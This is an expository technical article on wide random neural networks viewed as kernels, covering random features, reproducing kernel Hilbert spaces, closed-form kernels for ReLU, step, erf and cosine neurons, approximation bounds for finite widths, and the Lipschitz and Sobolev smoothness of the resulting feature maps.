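# Infinitely wide random neural networks as kernels: their feature maps and Lipschitz constants

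## Networks, kernels and feature maps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes to fit a set of examples. Before training, the weights are usually random. As a layer of this random network grows wider, the randomness averages out, leaving a fixed function k(x, y) of two inputs, called a kernel, which measures how similar x and y are. An older theory of kernels, from statistics and numerical analysis, gives each kernel a feature map, which sends every input to a point in a space of possibly infinite dimension. The Lipschitz constant of the feature map is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs.

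### Layers and random weights

A neuron takes an input x, a list of d numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and one further number b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. Its output is σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. A fully connected layer consists of N neurons side by side, each connected to every coordinate of the input and each with its own weights and bias. N is the width of the layer. The N outputs can serve as the input of a further layer, and so on. The simplest network of this kind has one hidden layer followed by a weighted sum:

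f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

It has two layers of weights, the w's and the v's, so L = 2 in the usual count.

Four activation functions matter here. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(u, 0), which has a kink at zero. The step function is 1 for positive u and 0 otherwise, so it jumps at zero. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The cosine is also smooth, and although it is rare in trained networks, it connects networks to some of the most common kernels. Much of the theory depends on how smooth the activation function is.

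If all neurons in a layer started out identical, gradient-based training would give them identical updates, and the layer would always behave like a single neuron. The standard remedy is to draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation γ. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons of this form, with the bias drawn from a separate distribution.

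Networks are hard to analyse because f isn't linear in its weights. Rosasco names two resulting problems in *Random Features, NTK & RKHS*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Adding the weights of two networks does not add the functions they compute, and the size of the weights is not a proper measure of the size of the function. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying every w and b by ten and dividing every v by ten changes the weights a lot but leaves the function unchanged. Both problems go away if one freezes the hidden layer at its random starting values and trains only the output weights v. The network is then an ordinary linear model in N fixed quantities, the outputs of the frozen neurons.

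### Kernels and their features

Any fixed function of the input can be a feature. A feature map φ collects features, possibly infinitely many, into one vector φ(x). A linear function of φ(x) can be nonlinear in x. For example, if φ(x) = (x, x²), the linear functions of the features have the form ax + bx². The only requirement on φ is that φ(x) lies in a Hilbert space, a vector space with an inner product ⟨·, ·⟩ in which every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Euclidean space is one example, and infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces behave much like it.

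Every feature map gives a kernel, k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩. Take inputs in the plane and the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)². Multiplying out gives

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²

which is the inner product of φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same three features of y. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the direct route is 5² = 25. The route through the features is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. The direct route is cheaper, and the saving grows with the dimension: for inputs with 1,000 coordinates the same kernel has 500,500 features, and one still needs only a single inner product and a squaring to evaluate it.

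One can also define a kernel without features, as a symmetric function k for which the double sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, whatever the points x₁, …, xₙ and the coefficients c₁, …, cₙ. Any function of the form ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ satisfies this condition, since the double sum is then the squared length of the vector c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ). Conversely, by the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, every function that satisfies the condition is the kernel of some feature map. Examples include the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) and the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖), which equal 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart. Both require infinitely many features.

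A kernel does not determine its feature map uniquely. The four features (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²) give (x·y)² just as well as the three above, and so does any rotation of them. But the distance between two feature vectors depends on the kernel alone:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)

So the question of how far a feature map separates two inputs has one answer per kernel, whichever features one writes down.

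### The functions a kernel can express

Among all the feature maps of a kernel there is a canonical one. It sends x to the function k(x, ·), which gives the similarity of x to every other point. Take all finite weighted sums of such functions, define the inner product of k(x, ·) and k(y, ·) to be k(x, y), and add the limits of convergent sequences. The result is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of the kernel. Its defining feature is the reproducing property,

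h(x) = ⟨h, φ(x)⟩

for every function h in the space and every input x. To evaluate h at x is to take an inner product with the feature vector of x, so every function in the RKHS is linear in the features.

The space has a norm ‖h‖ that measures the complexity of h. According to Rosasco's slides, ‖h‖ can be computed from any feature map φ as the smallest length of a weight vector v for which h(x) = ⟨v, φ(x)⟩ at every x. For the kernel (x·y)², the function x₁² + x₂² has weights (1, 0, 1) and norm √2, and the function x₁x₂ has weights (0, 1/√2, 0) and norm about 0.71. No weights produce the function x₁, so it isn't in the space.

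For kernels with infinitely many features the norm mostly charges for roughness. On the real line, the kernel ½·exp(−|x − y|) has squared norm

‖h‖² = ∫ h(x)² dx + ∫ h′(x)² dx

Squeezing a bump to a tenth of its width without changing its height makes the second integral ten times larger. More generally, when the kernel depends only on x − y, the squared norm is an integral over the frequencies in h, with each frequency weighted by the reciprocal of the kernel's Fourier transform. For the Laplace kernel in one dimension, the weight grows like the square of the frequency ω. For the Gaussian kernel, it grows like exp(ω²/2), so only extremely smooth functions have a finite norm.

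### Fitting data with a kernel

Suppose there are n training examples, inputs x₁, …, xₙ with targets t₁, …, tₙ. Kernel ridge regression looks for the function h in the RKHS that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − tᵢ)² + λ‖h‖²

The first term is the average squared error and the second is the price of the function, with a constant λ > 0 that sets the exchange rate between them. The search runs over a space that may be infinite-dimensional, yet the answer is a finite sum. Split h into a part that lies in the span of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) and a part orthogonal to it. By the reproducing property the orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it does nothing for the fit and only adds to the norm. The best h has no such part. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, a monograph on the two traditions that use kernels, give the solution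 in closed form:

ĥ(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ), with α = (K + nλI)⁻¹t

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values k(xᵢ, xⱼ), I is the identity matrix and t is the vector of targets.

As λ shrinks to zero, the solution converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the function of smallest RKHS norm that passes through every training point. If K is invertible, the interpolant has coefficients α = K⁻¹t and squared norm tᵀK⁻¹t.

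This norm is large when similar inputs have opposite targets. Suppose k(x, x) = 1 for every x and two training inputs have kernel value ρ = 0.99, so they are very similar. If both targets are 1, the squared norm of the interpolant is 2/(1 + ρ), about 1. If the targets are 1 and −1, it is 2/(1 − ρ) = 200, and it goes to infinity as the inputs approach each other.

The second tradition starts from probability. A Gaussian process is a random function F whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It is determined by the mean of F(x) at each x, which is often zero, and the covariance of F(x) and F(y) for each pair. The covariance is always a kernel, and every kernel is the covariance of some Gaussian process. Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1 has mean zero and covariance min(x, y). To learn from data, one conditions the random function on the observed targets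 and takes its conditional mean. Kanagawa and colleagues show that this mean is the minimum-norm interpolant for the same kernel. If the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance nλ, it is the kernel ridge regression solution. The equality for regression goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. Kanagawa and colleagues explain it by showing that both methods project the unknown value onto the span of the data, in two Hilbert spaces with the same inner products.

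### Lipschitz, Hölder and Sobolev smoothness

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant C such that the distance between f(x) and f(y) never exceeds C times the distance between x and y. The smallest such C is the Lipschitz constant, Lip(f). The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. The function √|x| has none. It rises by 0.01 between 0 and 0.0001, a hundred times the distance, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero. For a differentiable function on a convex region, Lip(f) is the supremum of the norm of its derivative. ReLU, tanh and cosine have Lipschitz constant 1. The step function has none because it jumps.

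Reverdi and colleagues care about this number because it can be used to certify robustness to adversarial changes in the input. Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of f(x), and f(x) = 2 at some input. If Lip(f) = 10, no change to that input smaller than 0.2 can flip the decision.

Hölder-1/2 continuity is a weaker condition, requiring only that outputs differ by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between the inputs. The function √|x| satisfies it with constant 1. On a bounded region every Lipschitz function is also Hölder-1/2, but not every Hölder-1/2 function is Lipschitz. The difference is large for small perturbations. With a Hölder constant of 1, moving the input by one millionth can change the output by one thousandth.

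Both definitions also apply to feature maps, with distances measured in the Hilbert space. For the Brownian kernel min(x, y), the distance formula gives ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = x + y − 2·min(x, y) = |x − y|. Inputs at distance δ therefore have feature vectors at distance √δ, so the feature map is Hölder-1/2 but not Lipschitz, even though the kernel is continuous.

Sobolev order describes a function's smoothness on average, whereas Lipschitz and Hölder constants describe the worst pair of points. A function has Sobolev order r if the squares of its derivatives up to order r have finite integrals. On the interval from −1 to 1, |x| has order 1, because its slope is ±1 everywhere except at zero, and a single point does not affect an integral. It does not have order 2, because the slope jumps. The definition extends to fractional r, with |x| having every order below 3/2 and the step function every order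 below 1/2. A function can have Sobolev order 1 without being Lipschitz. For example, |x| raised to the power 3/4 has order 1 on the same interval, but its slope is unbounded near zero.

The functions in an RKHS are usually described by their Sobolev order. For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional inputs, the RKHS is the Sobolev space of order (d + 1)/2, and its norm is within constant factors of the Sobolev norm. Its functions have one square-integrable derivative when d = 1 and five when d = 9, so the same kernel formula requires smoother functions as the input dimension grows.

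Every function in an RKHS is linear in the features, so its values at two inputs differ by at most its norm times the distance between their feature vectors. For a wide random network, the question is therefore how far apart the feature vectors of two nearby inputs can be, and what that distance implies for functions built on the features.

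## From a wide random layer to a kernel

The distance between two feature vectors depends only on the kernel, so the first step is to find the kernel of a wide random layer. This kernel is an average over neurons and has a short formula for several common activation functions.

### Averaging over neurons

Draw N neurons at random, each with its own weight vector w and bias b, and freeze them. For an input x, list their outputs and divide each by √N:

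φ_N(x) = (1/√N) · (σ(w₁·x + b₁), …, σ(w_N·x + b_N))

These N numbers are the random features of x. Their inner product with the random features of y is a kernel,

k_N(x, y) = ⟨φ_N(x), φ_N(y)⟩ = (1/N) · Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) σ(wⱼ·y + bⱼ)

The two factors of 1/√N multiply to 1/N, which turns the sum into an average. Without them the inner product would grow in proportion to the width.

This kernel is random, since another draw of neurons gives another k_N. But its N terms are independent copies of one random quantity, the product of a single neuron's outputs at x and at y. By the law of large numbers, their average converges to the expected value of that product, as long as the expected value is finite:

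k(x, y) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·y + b)]

This is the kernel of the infinitely wide layer. It depends on the activation function and the distribution of the weights and biases, but no longer on any particular draw of them.

Reverdi and colleagues work with a more general form, the integral kernel k(x, y) = E[ψ(ω, x) ψ(ω, y)], where ω is any random parameter and ψ(ω, ·) is any feature that depends on it. This is always a kernel because the expected value is an inner product, with one feature for every value of ω. For example, the Brownian kernel min(x, y) on the interval from 0 to 1 arises when ω is uniform on that interval and ψ(ω, x) is 1 if x exceeds ω and 0 otherwise. The product is then 1 exactly when ω lies below both x and y, which has probability min(x, y). So the Brownian kernel is the kernel of an infinitely wide layer of step neurons with weight 1 and random thresholds.

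*Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) traces fixed random weights in neural networks to Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, a model of the retina. The infinite-width limit came from Bayesian statistics. In the 1990s, Radford Neal proved that if the output weights are also random, the function computed by the network tends to a Gaussian process as the hidden layer grows. His proof gave no formula for the covariance of this process, which is needed to compute with it.

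### Kernels in closed form

In 1997 Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, supplied such a formula for the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 that looks much like tanh. For Gaussian weights and no bias it is

k(x, y) = (2/π) · arcsin( 2γ²x·y / √((1 + 2γ²‖x‖²)(1 + 2γ²‖y‖²)) )

For very long inputs this approaches 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between x and y. Almost every neuron then outputs nearly 1 or −1, so the limit depends only on how often x and y fall on the same side of a random hyperplane. Williams pointed out that Bayesian predictions from a large finite network required long random simulations, while predictions from the infinite network required solving only one system of n linear equations.

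Ten years later, Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, went the other way. They started from a kernel that people already used and looked for random neurons whose average product equals it. Take the activation √2·cos and a bias b uniform between 0 and 2π, and write a = w·x and c = w·y. A trigonometric identity gives

2 cos(a + b) cos(c + b) = cos(a − c) + cos(a + c + 2b)

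Averaging over b removes the second term, because 2b runs evenly through two full turns. What remains is the average of cos(w·(x − y)) over the weights. For Gaussian weights, w·(x − y) is a Gaussian number with mean zero and variance γ²‖x − y‖², and the expected cosine of a Gaussian number with variance s² is exp(−s²/2). Hence

k(x, y) = exp(−γ²‖x − y‖²/2)

This is the Gaussian kernel. Larger weights make the cosines oscillate faster, so the similarity of two inputs falls off over a shorter distance. The random bias removes the second term, which would otherwise make the kernel also depend on x + y.

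The same construction works for every continuous kernel that depends only on x − y. By Bochner's theorem, such a kernel is, up to a constant factor, the average of cos(w·(x − y)), where the distribution of w is the kernel's Fourier transform. For the Laplace kernel this is a Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails give the weights infinite variance.

The ReLU came in 2009, when Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, computed the kernels of a family of activations that includes the step function and the ReLU. The ReLU case without bias is short enough to derive. Take γ = 1 and two inputs of length 1 at angle θ. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y affects the outputs, and this part is a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. Let r be its length and ψ its angle from x, so that w·x = r cos ψ and w·y = r cos(ψ − θ). Both are positive when ψ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2,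 and otherwise the product of the two outputs is zero. The angle ψ is uniform and independent of r, and r² has expected value 2. Therefore

k(x, y) = 2 · (1/2π) · ∫ cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) dψ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π)

with the integral running from θ − π/2 to π/2. For inputs of other lengths and other values of γ, one multiplies by γ²‖x‖‖y‖, because scaling the argument of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Cho and Saul gave the name arc-cosine kernels to the whole family, since θ is the arc cosine of x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖). They define their kernels as twice the average, so that k(x, x) = ‖x‖² for the ReLU. With the plain average it is half that.

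Suppose the two unit inputs are 60 degrees apart. Then sin θ ≈ 0.866 and (π − θ) cos θ ≈ 1.047, so the kernel is 1.913/(2π) ≈ 0.304, compared with 0.5 for identical inputs. The squared distance between the feature vectors is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.304 ≈ 0.391, so the features are about 0.63 apart, while the inputs are 1 apart. At 90 degrees the kernel is 0.159. For opposite inputs it is zero, because no ReLU neuron without a bias is active at both x and −x.

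The other activations give different values for the same pair of inputs, again with γ = 1:

| Activation | Kernel for unit inputs at angle θ | Identical inputs | 60 degrees apart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | (π − θ)/(2π) | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| ReLU | (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π) | 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.609 |
| Error function | (2/π) · arcsin((2/3) cos θ) | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0.466 |
| √2·cos, random phase | exp(−(1 − cos θ)) | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

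The step kernel is simply the probability that a random neuron is active at both inputs.

The formulas in the first three rows also cover a Gaussian bias. If the bias has standard deviation β, appending a coordinate β/γ to x and leaving out the bias gives a weighted sum with the same distribution as w·x + b. With β = γ = 1, the two unit inputs become vectors of length √2 at an angle of about 41 degrees, and the ReLU kernel rises to 0.788, compared with 1 for identical inputs.

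Cho and Saul also tested these kernels in support vector machines, classifiers that use the data only through a kernel. They trained the classifiers on 12,000 small images to tell whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall. The error rates ranged from 22.36% to 25.64%, depending on the activation and the number of layers the kernel imitated. The best earlier results were 24.04% with a Gaussian kernel and 22.50% with a deep belief network, an early type of deep network. So the new kernels were competitive, although unlike the Gaussian kernel they have no width to tune.

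### How close a finite layer comes

A real layer has finitely many neurons, so its kernel k_N differs from k by a random error. The typical size of this error depends on the standard deviation of a single neuron's product. For the ReLU inputs 60 degrees apart, the squared product has expected value 0.707, by Cho and Saul's formula for squared ReLU neurons. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.304², gives a variance of 0.614, or a standard deviation of about 0.78. Averaging N independent products divides the standard deviation by √N, so halving the error requires four times as many neurons. The typical error is 0.078 with 100 neurons, about a quarter of the kernel's value, and 0.0078 with 10,000.

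Williams expected this rate from the central limit theorem and compared finite and infinite networks with a single input. The finite networks generally needed hundreds of hidden neurons to predict about as well as the infinite ones, though ten were enough for some samples.

If the products are bounded, large errors are exponentially rare. Rahimi and Recht use two features for each random weight vector, cos(w·x) and sin(w·x), whose combined product cos(w·(x − y)) always lies between −1 and 1. With N weight vectors, Hoeffding's inequality gives

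P(|k_N(x, y) − k(x, y)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−Nε²/2)

For an error of at least 0.1 to have a probability of at most 1%, 1,060 weight vectors suffice, whatever the input dimension.

That guarantee covers one pair of inputs, chosen before the draw. A learning method needs k_N to be accurate for all pairs at once, including inputs it has yet to see. Rahimi and Recht get there by covering the input region with a finite grid, applying Hoeffding's inequality at the grid points, and using the smoothness of the features to control the error in between. For the Gaussian kernel on a region of diameter D, the probability that the error reaches ε anywhere is at most

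256 · (√d·γD/ε)² · exp(−Nε²/(4(d + 2)))

The required N is of order (d/ε²) · log(√d·γD/ε), so it grows linearly with the dimension but only logarithmically with the size of the region. The constants are loose. For the unit ball in ten dimensions, with γ = 1 and the same error of 0.1 and failure probability of 1%, the bound gives about 88,500 weight vectors, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

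Harris extends the proof to any Lipschitz activation, including the ReLU and tanh, with a number of features proportional to the square of the activation's Lipschitz constant. The proof does not cover the step function, whose features can jump between grid points. Harris's result was motivated by brain circuits such as the cerebellum, where each neuron receives only a few of the inputs, and it includes the fully connected layer as a special case. All these results concern the values of the kernel. Reverdi and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz constant of φ_N also converges to that of the infinite feature map.

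### Training only the output weights

With the hidden neurons frozen, the network computes f(x) = ⟨v, φ_N(x)⟩, and only the N output weights v remain to be trained. Ridge regression chooses v to minimise

(1/n) · Σᵢ (⟨v, φ_N(xᵢ)⟩ − tᵢ)² + λ‖v‖²

Let Φ be the n × N matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v̂ = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀt

The matrices (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)Φᵀ and Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI) are equal, as one sees by multiplying out. Multiplying both by the two inverses shows that v̂ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹t. Now ΦΦᵀ is the matrix K_N of kernel values k_N(xᵢ, xⱼ), so the trained network is

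f̂(x) = α₁k_N(x, x₁) + … + αₙk_N(x, xₙ), with α = (K_N + nλI)⁻¹t

This is exactly the kernel ridge regression solution with k_N in place of k, at every width and for every draw of the neurons. The only approximation is using k_N instead of k.

The two formulas describe the same function but require different amounts of memory and computation. The kernel form uses an n × n matrix and on the order of n³ operations, while the feature form uses an n × N matrix and on the order of nN² + N³ operations. For n = 100,000 examples, the kernel matrix has ten billion entries. With N = 1,000 neurons, the feature matrix has a hundred million, and the computation drops from about 10¹⁵ operations to about 10¹¹. One can then discard the training examples and keep only the neurons and their output weights.

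Rahimi and Recht developed random features to make this saving. On a census dataset with 18,000 examples, ridge regression on features from 500 random weight vectors took 36 seconds and had an error of 5%, while the exact support vector machine took 13 minutes and had an error of 9%. Random cosines were less accurate than the exact method on a dataset of forest types with 522,000 examples, where 5,000 weight vectors gave an error of 11.6% after 71 minutes and the exact method reached 2.2% after 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht argue that the cosines suit problems that require smooth interpolation, while the forest data require something closer to memorisation. Another kind of random feature, based on which cell of a random grid contains the input, reached 2.2% on the forest data in 25 minutes.

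### How many neurons regression needs

In regression, the aim is a small error on new examples, and kernel accuracy matters as a means to that. The usual measure is the excess error, the expected squared error on a new example minus that of the best function in the RKHS. With n noisy examples and λ = 1/√n, exact kernel ridge regression has an excess error of order 1/√n, and no method can guarantee a better rate without further assumptions. Early bounds, including one by Rahimi and Recht, suggested that random features need N of order n to match this rate, which would cancel the savings.

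Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that about √n·log n features are enough when the targets are bounded, the RKHS contains a best function, and the features are continuous and bounded in absolute value by a constant κ. For a million examples, that is about 14,000 features, ignoring constants. The computation then takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³, up to logarithmic factors, with the same guarantee.

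With √n features, each kernel value is off by about n^(−1/4), or 0.03 for a million examples, which is much more than the target excess error of 0.001. Ridge regression can still reach this target because its penalty λ makes it less sensitive to some errors in the kernel. A kernel splits into orthogonal directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its share of the average of k(x, x), and ridge regression nearly ignores the directions whose eigenvalues are far below λ. The eigenvalues add up to at most κ², so at most κ²/λ = κ²√n of them can exceed λ. The random features need to reproduce only those directions, which takes about as many features as there are directions, times a logarithm.

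Cosine, tanh and error-function neurons satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights do not, because a Gaussian weight can be arbitrarily large. For the ReLU kernel without bias, one can instead draw a direction u uniformly from the unit sphere and use the feature √d·γ·max(u·x, 0). The average product of this feature at two inputs is the same arc-cosine kernel, because the length of a Gaussian weight vector is independent of its direction and its squared length averages dγ². The feature is bounded whenever the inputs are, but κ² grows with the dimension.

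Nguyen and Mücke (2025), in *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods*, credit a 2023 result by Lanthaler and Nelsen with removing the logarithm from the required number of features, which leaves √n. Their own theorem keeps the logarithm but covers gradient descent and its accelerated versions as well as ridge regression. Those methods have no penalty, and the number of training steps plays the role of 1/λ. Gradient descent also keeps benefiting from a smoother target function past the level at which ridge regression stops. When the problem is easier than the worst case, the error can fall faster than 1/√n, but Rudi and Rosasco show that reaching the faster rate may take more features, unless one draws them from a distribution adapted to the data.

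The assumption that the target lies in the RKHS is often doubtful, because functions in these spaces are very smooth. Wang (2026) relaxes it in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*. Let r measure the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel, with r = 1/2 at the border of the RKHS and smaller values outside it. Let p measure the size of the RKHS, so that the number of kernel eigenvalues above λ grows like λ^(−p). Earlier theory guaranteed the best possible rate when 2r + p > 1. Wang replaces the 1 with a number between p and 1 that depends on how far the RKHS can be enlarged before it contains unbounded functions. In the most favourable case this number equals p, so the guarantee holds for every positive r.

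The Laplace kernel, on a bounded region with evenly spread data, is such a case. Here the old condition requires the target to have Sobolev order above 1/2, which excludes any function with a jump, while the new one allows every positive order. Wang also allows heavy-tailed noise, such as occasional extreme measurement errors. With such noise, the guarantee needs more training examples to take effect but, up to logarithmic factors, no more random features.

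## Describing the feature map and the functions it can express

A layer of N frozen neurons maps an input x to a list of N numbers. As N grows, the inner products of these lists converge to the kernel, but the lists keep getting longer, so the feature map φ of the infinitely wide layer needs its own description. It has three exact descriptions: φ(x) can be a function of the weights, a function of a second input or, when the inputs lie on a sphere, a sequence of coordinates.

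### A function on weight space

Fix x and let the neuron vary. Every possible neuron, that is, every pair (w, b), has some output at x, and φ(x) is the function that assigns to each neuron its output:

φ(x): (w, b) ↦ σ(w·x + b)

For ReLU neurons without bias and inputs in the plane, the graph of φ(x) is a surface over the plane of weights w. The surface is flat at height zero where w·x is negative and a ramp where w·x is positive. Rotating x rotates the ramp, and doubling x doubles its slope. The N random features of a finite layer are the values of φ(x) at N random weight vectors, divided by √N.

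Let P be the distribution of the weights and biases. The functions φ(x) lie in the Hilbert space L²(P), which contains every function u(w, b) for which E[u(w, b)²] is finite. The inner product of two such functions is the average of their product over P, so ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ is the average of σ(w·x + b)σ(w·y + b), which is the kernel.

A linear function of the features is an inner product with some fixed u:

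h(x) = ⟨u, φ(x)⟩ = ∫ u(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dP(w, b)

This is a network whose hidden layer contains every possible neuron, and u(w, b) is the output weight of neuron (w, b). Reverdi and colleagues prove that these networks make up the whole RKHS, and that ‖h‖² is the smallest value of E[u²] among all u that produce h. If we draw N neurons and give neuron j the output weight vⱼ = u(wⱼ, bⱼ)/√N, then ⟨v, φ_N(x)⟩ tends to h(x) and ‖v‖² tends to E[u²] as N grows. The penalty λ‖v‖² in ridge regression is therefore the finite-width version of the penalty on the RKHS norm.

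The word "smallest" is necessary because many u produce the same h. A ReLU neuron with weights 2w and no bias outputs twice as much as the one with weights w, so we can move output weight from one to the other without changing h. Output weights can also cancel. If the average of q(w, b)σ(w·x + b) is zero for every x, we call q a null function, and adding it to u leaves h unchanged.

For ReLU neurons in the plane, q(w) = cos 3ψ is a null function, where ψ is the angle of w. The ReLU is max(t, 0) = t/2 + |t|/2. Replacing w by −w flips the sign of cos 3ψ but not of |w·x|, so their product averages to zero. The product of cos 3ψ and w·x also averages to zero, because as ψ makes a full turn, w·x goes through one period and cos 3ψ goes through three.

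*On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions* (Bach, 2015) describes the u that minimizes E[u²]. Every u can be written in exactly one way as u₀ + q, where q is a null function and u₀ is orthogonal to all null functions. Since E[u²] = E[u₀²] + E[q²], the minimizer always exists and is u₀.

For ReLU neurons without bias, u(w) = (2/γ²)·a·w produces the linear function h(x) = a·x. To see this, write σ(w·x) = (w·x + |w·x|)/2. The |w·x| term averages to zero against u because u is odd, and the other term gives (1/γ²)·E[(a·w)(w·x)] = a·x. A null function averages to zero against both σ(w·x) and σ(−w·x), and therefore against their difference, w·x. Since u is linear in w, it is orthogonal to every null function, so it has the smallest norm of all the functions that produce h. The RKHS norm of h is therefore √E[u²] = 2‖a‖/γ. Two neurons are enough to compute a·x,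 since σ(a·x) − σ(−a·x) = a·x, but for a ≠ 0 the u with the smallest norm gives nonzero weight to almost every neuron.

### Why all feature maps of a kernel agree

The canonical feature map sends x to the function k(x, ·). For a wide layer, this function is itself a network with u = φ(x), meaning that each neuron's output weight equals its own output at x. The network's value at input y is E[σ(w·x + b)σ(w·y + b)] = k(x, y). The rule that turns u into h therefore turns the function φ(x) on weight space into the function k(x, ·) on input space. Reverdi and colleagues show that this rule preserves inner products between functions that are orthogonal to all null functions.

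The same holds for any two feature maps φ and ψ of one kernel. Matching each finite sum c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ) with c₁ψ(x₁) + … + cₙψ(xₙ) preserves length, because both sums have squared length Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). By taking limits, this matching extends to an isometry between everything the two sets of features span. The two sets of feature vectors therefore have the same shape and differ only in how they are placed in the surrounding space.

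The Brownian kernel min(x, y) on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how different two feature maps can look. Besides the step neurons with random thresholds, it has a feature map that consists of infinitely many sines,

√2 · sin((n − ½)πx)/((n − ½)π), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

With the step neurons, the squared distance between the feature vectors of the inputs 0 and 1 is 1, because every neuron outputs 0 for one input and 1 for the other. With the sines, it is the sum of 2/((n − ½)²π²) over n ≥ 1, which begins 0.811 + 0.090 + 0.032 and also equals 1.

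We can therefore compute the Lipschitz constant of a feature map in whichever description is easiest. Different random layers can also have the same kernel. For example, ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights share a kernel with ReLU neurons whose weights are drawn from a sphere. *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that without biases, every distribution of weights with no preferred direction gives this kernel up to a constant factor.

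The agreement does not hold at finite width. For two unit inputs in the plane at an angle of 60 degrees, the product of one neuron's outputs has variance 0.61 with Gaussian weights but only 0.26 with weights from a circle of the matching radius, so the circle weights need fewer than half as many neurons for the same accuracy. This advantage disappears in high dimension because the length of a Gaussian vector hardly varies there.

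### Coordinates on the sphere

Now let all inputs have length 1, so that they lie on a sphere of dimension m = d − 1. Rotating a Gaussian weight vector does not change its distribution, so the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. The spherical harmonics, which extend Fourier series from the circle to higher spheres, are natural coordinates for all such kernels. On the circle (m = 1), they are the constant 1 and the functions √2·cos ℓθ and √2·sin ℓθ for ℓ = 1, 2, 3, …. On larger spheres, the harmonics of degree ℓ are certain polynomials of degree ℓ in the coordinates of x, and the number of independent ones grows like ℓ^(m−1). We write Y_{ℓ,i} for the i-th harmonic of degree ℓ, scaled so that its square averages 1 over the sphere.

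Multiplying a function h(y) by k(x, y) and averaging over all y on the sphere gives a smoothed version of h. If h is a harmonic of degree ℓ, the result is the same harmonic times a number μ_ℓ ≥ 0, the eigenvalue for that degree. The kernel is then

k(x, y) = Σ_ℓ μ_ℓ Σᵢ Y_{ℓ,i}(x) Y_{ℓ,i}(y)

and φ(x) has the coordinates √μ_ℓ · Y_{ℓ,i}(x). A function with expansion h = Σ a_{ℓ,i} Y_{ℓ,i} has squared norm

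‖h‖² = Σ a²_{ℓ,i}/μ_ℓ

and belongs to the RKHS exactly when this sum is finite. Where μ_ℓ is zero, the coefficients a_{ℓ,i} must be zero too. The eigenvalues depend on how one averages over the inputs, here uniformly, but the norm depends only on the kernel.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) works out the eigenvalues by hand for ReLU neurons without bias on the circle. With Gaussian weights and γ = 1, they are 2/π² for degree 0, 1/8 for degree 1, 2/(π²(ℓ² − 1)²) for even degrees ℓ ≥ 2, and zero for odd degrees ℓ ≥ 3.

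| Degree ℓ | Eigenvalue μ_ℓ | Share of ‖φ(x)‖² | Norm of √2·cos ℓθ (of the constant 1 for ℓ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 40.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 50.0% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.0225 | 9.0% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.36% | 33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 6 | 0.00017 | 0.07% | 78 |

The first three rows account for more than 99.5% of the squared length of φ(x). For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the terms up to degree 6 add up to 0.304, which matches the closed formula. The last column shows how the norm increases with frequency. It grows like ℓ², and differentiating cos ℓθ twice also multiplies it by ℓ², so a function has a finite norm only if its second derivative is square-integrable, which corresponds to Sobolev order 2.

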